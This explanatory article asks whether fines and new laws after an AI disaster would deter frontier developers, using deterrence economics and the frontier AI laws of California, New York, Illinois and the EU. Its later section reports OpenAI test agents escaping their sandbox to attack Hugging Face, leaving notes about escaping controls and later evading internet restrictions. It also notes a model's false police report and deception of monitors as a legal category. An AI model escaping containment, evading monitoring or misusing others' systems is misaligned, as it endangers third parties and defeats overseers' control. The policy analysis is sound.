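# Whether fines and new laws after an AI disaster are enough to deter large AI companies

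## The claim and how to judge it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are subject to the same general laws as other companies. If a company's product or activity harms people, regulators can fine the company, the injured can sue it, prosecutors can charge it, and legislators can change the rules for the whole industry. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of a major nuclear accident, so nobody knows which of these responses would follow one or how severe they would be. The question mostly concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

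A common prediction is that a large AI company whose system caused a catastrophe would face only fines and new laws, and that these would not be enough. This combines a forecast with a judgement, and either could be true without the other. If courts bankrupted the company, the forecast would be wrong but the judgement would be unaffected. If only fines and new laws followed, they might still be enough, as they arguably are for many ordinary product faults.

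Taken literally, the forecast already looks doubtful, because injured people can and do sue. In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations that its chatbot ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death and mental distress. A more defensible version is that any other consequences for the company after a catastrophe would be small compared with both the harm and what the company stood to gain by taking the risk. Their size matters for deterrence, which is the effect an expected penalty has on what a company does before any harm occurs.

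### Whether a disaster would move governments

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told the same story at least twice in 2026. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, from February, he recalled the chief executive of a leading AI company who found the scenarios so grim that the best case was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor accident of 1986, because it would at least get governments to regulate. Nils Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, a July 2026 post about his podcast interview with Russell, gives a fuller version. In it, the executive, whom Russell would not name, does not expect governments to step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". He thinks the alternative is that they do nothing until something bigger and irreversible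 happens.

Russell described to Gilman how large such an event might be. Hackers' tools might black out a whole country or shut down its banks and payments for weeks, killing people who depend on hospitals and medicine deliveries, or an engineered pathogen might cause the disaster. He estimated that Chernobyl itself killed around four thousand people and cost roughly a trillion dollars in today's money.

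The story is second-hand and the executive is anonymous, so nobody can ask him what he meant by regulation. Even taken at face value, it supports only part of the forecast. The executive expects new laws serious enough to head off something worse, but Russell reports nothing about what would happen to the company that caused the disaster.

Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, doubts that a disaster would reliably bring even the new law. She imagines several thousand intensive-care patients dying because the AI in charge of their machines decides that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. News of the deaths comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power outage, another blames a bad firmware update, and lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has moved on or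 does not believe it. Elmore thinks an event changes minds only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Her example is hypothetical, and she has a stake in the conclusion that campaigning matters, because she founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Still, the confusion she describes is plausible, and it would hinder a lawsuit as much as a new law.

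Matthew Barnett takes nearly the opposite view in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He objects to "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the premise in many stories about AI that society will overlook the danger. His evidence was the political activity of 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI safety, a British summit, a hearing in Congress, and a statement by leading scientists warning of extinction. All of this happened while AI was still, in his words, "relatively harmless". He also quotes Stefan Schubert's reply to a scenario in which an AI-made virus kills about a thousand people and drops out of the news as fast as an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible because people understand oil spills and do not expect one to lead to many more, whereas deaths caused by a new, poorly understood and fast-improving technology would make them afraid of what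 comes next. Barnett estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception by the most powerful models. He clarified in the comments that he was predicting how the response would develop and did not think the policies of the time were sufficient.

The record since then is mixed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in August 2026 Axios described federal AI legislation as slow-moving. But Gilman recounts that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because of the cyberattack skills it had shown in testing. Nobody had died, yet the government went straight to a much blunter measure than a fine. Barnett therefore seems right that a scare can be enough to make a government act, although this one lifted the restrictions a couple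 of weeks later.

Barnett expects strict rules as AI spreads, while Russell's executive expects them only after mass casualties. Neither says much about the penalty for the company at fault. The best evidence on that comes from how companies in other industries were penalized, or not, after causing disasters.

### Four tests of an adequate response

To judge whether a response is enough, one has to decide what it is for. Four purposes cover most of what people want from the law after a disaster:

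1. It compensates the victims.
2. It makes care worth its cost in advance, so that a company that thinks only about money still takes the precautions that are worth taking.
3. It prevents a repeat, whether by the same company or by a rival with a similar system.
4. It still works when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

A response can do well on one of these tests and badly on the rest. A relief fund paid for by taxpayers compensates victims but doesn't deter anyone. Dissolving the company stops it from causing another disaster, but may also eliminate the earnings that could have paid the victims. The list leaves out retribution. Many people would want a guilty company to suffer regardless of the effects, and they could add that as a fifth test, but it wouldn't strengthen the case for a modest fine.

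A good law passed after an AI disaster may do more than any payment to prevent a repeat, because it binds every developer from then on. It does not by itself give the victims anything. It also does little to make developers more careful before the disaster, since it can only do so through fear of future rules, and those rules would apply to careful and careless companies alike. A developer that cuts corners keeps all of the savings and, if things go wrong, shares the burden of the new law with its competitors.

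### Fines, damages and fault

A fine is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a rule. Statutes usually cap the amount, which need not depend on the harm done. Axios notes, for example, that regulators can fine a company under the European Union's AI Act for failing to label AI-generated content properly. A company could break such a rule without hurting anyone, or cause a disaster while following every rule and owe no fine.

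Damages go to the people harmed, and their loss determines the amount. Courts in some countries, especially the United States, may also award the plaintiff punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the defendant and deter similar conduct.

Whether a company owes damages depends on the rule of liability. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its activity causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts mostly keep this rule for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Under negligence, the ordinary rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he doubts judges would hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they regard the technology as useful to society. Injured people would then have to show that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored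 or safeguarded its system, while the norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still forming. Calo still thinks negligence can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

The injured must also work out whom to sue. Axios describes an Australian man who asked his AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. Responsibility might lie with the maker of the model, the cloud provider that hosted it, the company that built the agent, or the user. Nobody will fight hard in court over a fitness class, but the same question matters more after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents related to that incident.

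### What the payment has to equal

The economics of deterrence assumes that a company weighs the size of a penalty by the chance of paying it. Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham reasoned this way in the eighteenth century, and the economist Gary Becker gave the idea its modern form in a 1968 article on crime and punishment. If violators pay only one time in four, a penalty equal to the harm costs them, on average, a quarter of the harm, so the penalty has to be four times as large to make up the difference.

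Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply this to the courts. In their view a court concerned with deterrence should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. *Financial Economic Theory of Punitive Damages* writes their rule out as a formula:

D = H × (1/p)

Here D is the total the company should pay, H is the harm, and p is the probability that a court holds it liable. The formula takes for granted that the company has the money. If A stands for everything it could pay with, including its insurance, then the most it can expect to lose from a disaster is

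p × (the smaller of D and A)

Full deterrence needs this quantity to equal H. That takes an award of H/p and a company with at least H/p to its name.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much these two conditions matter. Suppose a frontier developer could spend $500 million on a precaution that would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. This would reduce expected harm by $1 billion, twice what the precaution costs, so society should want it. The company's incentive to buy it depends on what the company would pay after the disaster. Suppose too that the company has $40 billion in assets, except where the table assumes otherwise, and that it would be liable whether or not it took care.

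| What the company would pay after the disaster | What the precaution is worth to the company | Does it spend the $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| A fine of $2 billion | $20 million | No |
| Full damages, up to its $40 billion of assets | $400 million | No |
| Full damages of $100 billion, from a company that has the money | $1 billion | Yes |
| $100 billion, but only half of such disasters end in payment | $500 million | It breaks even |
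| $200 billion, with half of such disasters ending in payment | $1 billion | Yes |

Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and makes a disaster one percentage point less likely. If the fine for a disaster is $2 billion, the precaution saves the company an expected $20 million in fines, or 4% of its cost. The fine would have to exceed $50 billion before the precaution paid for itself. The company could also lose customers, staff and share value, and for moderate harms those losses may deter it more than the law does. But its losses cannot exceed what it is worth. If it is worth $40 billion, it would pay only $400 million to make total ruin one percentage point less likely, which is less than the precaution costs.

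In the fourth line of the table, the company faces a close decision only because this precaution costs $500 million. At $600 million, the precaution would still be a bargain for society, but the company would turn it down. The award must reach $200 billion before the company will buy every precaution of this kind that is worth buying for society.

In separate work, Polinsky and Shavell favour basing penalties on the harm caused rather than on the wrongdoer's gain, partly because courts make mistakes. In their example, a person skips a $1,000 precaution and causes $10,000 of harm. Making him pay what he saved would take the profit out of carelessness, but if the court put his gain slightly too low, the careless act would stay profitable. A similar mistake about the much larger harm would still leave it unprofitable. Penalties based on gain deter even less when disasters are rare. If the AI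 developer saved $500 million by skipping its precaution and had to hand that back only when disaster struck, a 2% chance, the expected penalty would be $10 million.

The table assumes strict liability. A negligence rule would change the result, and for the better in the company's weakest case. If courts regard the precaution as part of reasonable care, a company that buys it owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Without the precaution, the company faces a 2% chance of losing all $40 billion, an expected loss of $800 million. Spending $500 million on the precaution therefore becomes worthwhile, even though the company could never cover the full damage.

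This advantage of negligence is easily lost. If only half of such cases end in payment, the expected loss drops to $400 million and the company skips the precaution again. The result also requires a court to know that a reasonable developer would have taken the precaution, which is hard to know while the norms are unsettled. Under negligence, a careful company also pays nothing for the 1% risk that remains, even though that risk imposes $1 billion of expected harm on other people. The company therefore has no financial reason to ask whether it should run the system at all.

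### Escaping payment and being unable to pay

The two conditions for full deterrence can fail separately. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that earlier writers conflated these failures, and they propose distinguishing injurers whom the law fails to catch from injurers who are insolvent.

An AI company might never have to pay, for several reasons. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to establish liability properly. It is also possible that nobody identifies the cause in time, as with Elmore's hospitals. But Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she said, a court can infer fault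 from that alone. Her example is about as clear as such cases get, and fault would be much harder to establish if an AI agent brought down a power grid by attacking it through several companies' software.

Larger awards can in principle make up for a low chance of payment, but not for a company's inability to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full what it legally owes, and stresses that this can realistically happen to firms as well as individuals. Under strict liability, such a company takes too little care because it ignores the harm it will never pay for. The developer in the example would pay at most $40 billion, whether a court ordered it to pay $100 billion or $1 trillion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases, before a catastrophe happens.

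A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that no single firm could cover the damage from a sufficiently catastrophic event. For comparison, it cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Assets of $40 billion would cover 0.25% of that, or 4% of Russell's figure for Chernobyl. A much richer company would still fall far short, and its wealth on paper might not help, because investors price AI companies on their expected future and would lower that price just as the claims arrived. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, further damage adds nothing to its financial incentive to prevent it, so a company with $40 billion has the same financial reason to avoid a $40 billion disaster as a $16 trillion one.

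Economists have looked for ways around this. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers letting only companies with enough money or insurance take part in a dangerous activity. Both requirements can make companies more careful. Insurance does so when the insurer can see how careful the company is; otherwise it weakens the incentive, because the insurer pays for the accident. The post on Oxford Law Blogs proposes instead to make frontier developers jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot pay, which would also give each of them a reason to monitor the others. This would increase the money available for damages, perhaps greatly, but the amount would still be limited.

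### What heavy penalties might cost

Some people accept that fines are weak but still oppose anything stronger, because they think heavy penalties would do more harm by slowing progress than they would prevent. Barnett similarly worries that hasty legislation would reduce some AI risks slightly while doing great harm elsewhere. He cites the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a US law against circumventing copy protection that critics say discouraged cryptography research around the world. Shavell's analysis also cautions that a minimum asset requirement can keep out small companies whose work would have been worthwhile.

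The deterrence formula gives a partial answer, because it sets a maximum payment as well as a minimum. A payment of exactly H/p discourages only conduct that harms others more than it benefits the company. Anything higher starts to discourage useful work. But a developer does not collect all the benefits of what it makes. If a new model yields $10 of value to the world for every $1 of profit, a company that pays for all of the harm may abandon a project that was worth doing. This seems to be the best economic argument against full liability, and it applies most strongly to the most beneficial systems.

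How much weight it deserves depends on how large the benefits are. Gilman cites Russell's estimate that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board, has a net present value of about $15 quadrillion. At a discount rate of 5%, a year's delay costs more than $700 trillion, over forty times the pandemic figure. But a permanent catastrophe would lose the whole $15 quadrillion, so on these assumptions a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, before counting lives. Most precautions would cause a much shorter delay. The estimate is a guess about a technology that may not arrive in the form Russell has in mind, so the arithmetic settles nothing, but it does show that enormous benefits don't justify carelessness about the risk of losing them.

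### Disasters that leave nobody to pay

All of this reasoning relies on the threat of payment, which requires someone to enforce it and someone left to pay. If a disaster destroyed the courts, the company, or most of the people who might sue, the chance of payment would be zero. No fine could make up for that, because harm divided by a zero chance of payment is undefined. Raising the cap on fines, doubling the damages or requiring more insurance would not change the company's expected loss from that disaster.

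Russell's account suggests that the prospect of suffering in a disaster along with everyone else is not enough to make an AI company's executives careful. Gilman describes the heads of the leading companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they would stop if everyone else agreed to. Executives who believe a rival will take the same risk anyway don't expect holding back to protect even themselves.

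Only measures that act beforehand can therefore influence such a disaster. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, from September 2026, Russell compared merely slowing AI development to driving at a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier across the road that developers could pass only after demonstrating that their systems were safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines already must.

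## What fines AI laws now allow

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on the most capable AI models. Russell wants developers to have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, but none of these laws requires that. They rely mainly on safety plans and incident reports, backed by fines. Whether those fines deter a company depends on both their size and what the company can be fined for.

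### California's SB 53

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

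A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping human control.

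Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own framework, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

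Causing a disaster isn't one of the four grounds for a fine under SB 53. If a model helped a terrorist make a pathogen that killed a thousand people, its developer would owe nothing under the law as long as it had published a proper framework, followed it, described the risks honestly and reported the disaster within the 15 days allowed. If it had broken its framework in one respect, it would owe at most $1 million, a thousandth of the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage.

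The developer also writes its own framework. SB 53 lists the topics the framework must cover, such as how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, but does not set how much risk is acceptable. A fine for breaking the framework therefore gives the company a reason to promise little. However, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This puts some pressure on the company not to weaken its commitments, because the public can see the change.

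Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. Developers also don't have to report most near misses. If thieves steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or its developer loses control of it, the event counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test meant to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is therefore arguable whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face break-in.

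### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Its penalty clause, *Section 1427 Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), has the same four grounds as California's and also leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The final text of Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the same amounts and adds a fifth ground for fines, which is failing to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. Neither of the other states requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on what it finds. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. These requirements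 should make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its framework, although the auditor checks compliance with the law and does not decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will also forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement covers little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is weaker than a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, and Illinois sets the same penalty.

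Disaster victims cannot sue under any of the three state laws. New York and Illinois expressly prohibit such suits, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines. California and Illinois preserve other legal remedies, so victims can still sue for negligence. Under New York's law, a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible. California's SB 53 provides for private suits only by employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers. A court can award them legal fees if they win.

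### The stronger bills that came before

The bill that New York's legislature first passed was much stricter. Under the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Developers would have had to report some near misses, including the theft of a model's weights, if they were clear evidence of increased risk.

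Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law, SB 53. The final penalty clause sets no fine for an unreasonably risky release and doesn't mention injunctions, and its maximum fines are a tenth of the original ones. Amendments to SB 53 had also lowered its maximum fine from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Legislature analysis.

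The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further than either. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. For violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training the first time and up to 30% after that. The maximum penalty would therefore have grown with the size of the project but not with the size of the disaster.

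According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), Newsom used his veto message to stress the importance of getting the rules right and to tell a working group to study the matter. SB 53's opening provisions endorse that group's principles.

### The European Union

Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's guidance, the rules also bind American companies that place their models on the EU market. The percentage applies to the turnover of the whole corporate group, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, so a fine on Google over an AI model could be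 based partly on its advertising revenue.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on general-purpose models, withholds information, refuses access to a model for evaluation, or fails to take a measure the Commission has requested. Those rules include Article 55, which requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. A company could therefore be fined for careless mitigation even if all its documents were in order. This comes closer than the state laws to penalising dangerous conduct. A disaster would be evidence of carelessness, though not a violation in itself. Victims receive nothing under Article 101 and would have to claim damages under other laws.

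A separate clause, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* reproduces, allows fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for practices that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Breaches of several other duties, including those on providers of "high-risk" systems, can bring fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. National authorities, rather than the Commission, enforce this clause. A frontier developer might be fined under it for selling a hiring tool built on its model, for example, but the clause is less relevant to a catastrophe caused by the model itself.

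### The fines measured in revenue

Flat fines and percentage fines can be compared by how long a company takes to bring in the money. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed this figure, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If it is right, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes.

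| Maximum fine | Amount | Time OpenAI needs to take it in |
|---|---|---|
| New York or Illinois, a full year without a disclosure statement | $365,000 | Under 3 minutes |
| California, any violation; New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 7.5 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 22.5 minutes |
| RAISE Act as first passed, later violation | $30 million | 3 hours 45 minutes |
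| SB 1047, first violation, if training used $1 billion of computing power | $100 million | 12.5 hours |
| EU, general-purpose models (3%) | $2.1 billion | 11 days |
| EU, banned practices (7%) | $4.9 billion | 26 days |

The European rows assume that turnover in the previous year was also $70 billion. A fast-growing company's would have been lower. If revenue had tripled in a year, a fine of 3% of the previous year's turnover would be 1% of current revenue, or less than four days' worth.

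A company that spends most of its revenue would certainly notice a $2.1 billion fine. But a fine of about that size made the hypothetical developer's $500 million precaution worth only about $20 million to it, and a $1 million fine would make the precaution worth $10,000.

The state fines also look small next to what a company could lose by obeying its framework. Suppose OpenAI's framework required it to postpone a release until it had fixed a dangerous flaw. If the delay reduced its revenue by only 1%, OpenAI would lose $1.9 million a day, nearly twice California's maximum fine for a violation. A company that weighed only the fine against the lost revenue would go ahead with the release.

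### What could make the total larger

The state maximums apply to each violation, and SB 53 does not define what counts as one. A court might treat a misleading safety report as a single violation or count each misleading statement in it. Even so, California would have to prove 192 violations, each deserving the maximum, to fine OpenAI one day's revenue. The $500 million precaution would pay for itself only if there were 50,000 such violations. The same conduct might also break the law in all three states once their duties apply, but the fines for three first violations would total at most $3 million.

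Losing access to a market could cost a company more than a fine. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. If Europe brought in a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, losing that income for two months would cost about $2.3 billion, more than the 3% fine. A recall could also keep the model from doing further damage, unlike a fine for past conduct.

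The totals could also fall. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and bills before Congress could replace some of the state rules.

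### The case for transparency over punishment

Defenders of these laws can reply that the fines are meant to get documents published, and that $1 million may be plenty because publishing is cheap. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* quotes a supporter of the original RAISE Act, who described it as holding companies to "even less than what they promised" while setting a baseline. Some large AI companies accept this approach. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports, and it passed the state's House unanimously.

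Legislators do not yet know which precautions to require, and incident reports can help them learn before a disaster happens. Published frameworks could also help people who sue a company for negligence, since they show what the company thought careful development required. That would ease the lack of disclosure that Kierans and colleagues criticised, and it could add far more to a company's expected losses than the fines do. Suppose a company has $40 billion in assets and a disaster would cost more than that. If better evidence raises from 50% to 60% the chance that the company has to pay, its expected loss from the disaster rises by $4 billion.

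But the company then has a strong reason to hide the evidence. If an honest incident report might expose it to $40 billion in damages, a $1 million fine for not reporting is a poor deterrent. California and Illinois also exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a victim could not get one from the state through a public-records request. Whistleblower protections may matter more than the fines here, because they make it more likely that someone inside the company will tell the attorney general. SB 53's findings state that safety will depend on developers taking "due care" as well as on disclosure, but the law leaves developers to define due care in their own frameworks.

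Two further California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law in September 2026. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed letting approved private bodies certify AI systems and giving certified developers a defence if injured people sued them. AB 1405 began as a scheme for registering AI auditors. Certification alone adds a check on developers, but such a defence would also lower the damages they can expect to pay, so offering it is worthwhile only if the certifiers prevent more harm than the threat of those damages would have.

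Probably no frontier developer has yet paid a fine under these laws. New York cannot impose one before 2027, and Illinois's duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start in 2028. The European Commission has been able to fine companies only since August, and it must first send a company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. California has had the most time to impose a fine, but when its attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, he relied on older law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. He requested a penalty of $2,500 per violation.

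## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for developers. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

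The break-in was a near miss, an event that did limited harm but could easily have done far more. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A near miss can show which legal tools governments use first and how much a company changes before anyone penalizes it, but not what governments would do after thousands of deaths.

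### From disclosure to the first lawsuits

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI accepted that its agents were responsible. Elmore feared that people would argue about the cause of a disaster until the public lost interest, but that did not happen here.

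Within weeks, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). By 4 August, 15 attorneys general had told the company to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Neither step burdened OpenAI much, but both made it more likely that a later court would have the evidence to hold the company liable. The European Commission was also in contact with OpenAI about the incident.

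Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Thomas's *Arizona investigating OpenAI, other firms over possible rogue agents* reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency.

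The longer-lasting controls did not prevent another failure. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause in training its most capable models. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of California's later complaint, dates this pause from 25 September to 1 October.

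Three more responses came at the end of September. On the 29th, a public-interest law group filed a lawsuit. The same day, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit. The accord is nonbinding (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), so a company faces no penalty under it for ignoring it. On the 30th, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) presents the FTC's inquiry as a consequence of the break-in and warns that such investigations can take years. However, Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. If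 so, the break-in may have added to the inquiry but didn't start it.

Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, asked OpenAI for computing power instead of suing. That may have been sensible for Hugging Face, since computing power is useful to an AI company and lawsuits are slow. But a private arrangement produces no judgment and sets no precedent for the next victim, and a court can award punitive damages only to someone who sues. Weil's proposal to punish near misses therefore depends on victims being willing to sue, and a company that works with the whole AI industry has reasons not to.

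Four advocacy groups tried a broader approach on 12 November, asking a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups and their lawyers, who include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Besides OpenAI's incidents, they list a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. They also cite a stock-market filing from the same week in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, which implies that Anthropic could be unable to pay the damages.

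Unlike a state, private parties such as these groups can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have themselves lost money or property through the conduct. Many of the people an AI disaster would hurt have lost nothing yet.

### California's case against OpenAI

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the break-in, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

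The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", rather than simply a case of agents going rogue, because OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably. It alleges that OpenAI nevertheless removed safeguards from the models during experiments and ran the experiments in a test environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

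Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring that it did not have. According to Headwaters Wire, he also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety policy. This is an early example of how a published framework can help someone who sues the company that wrote it, since Bonta would have had fewer promises to accuse OpenAI of breaking if it had published nothing.

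The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that interferes with a whole community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. Bonta adds in the complaint that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments, which is close to the economists' reasoning about deterrence. A nuisance claim also suits a near miss better than a claim for damages does, because the state doesn't have to wait for the most serious harm to occur.

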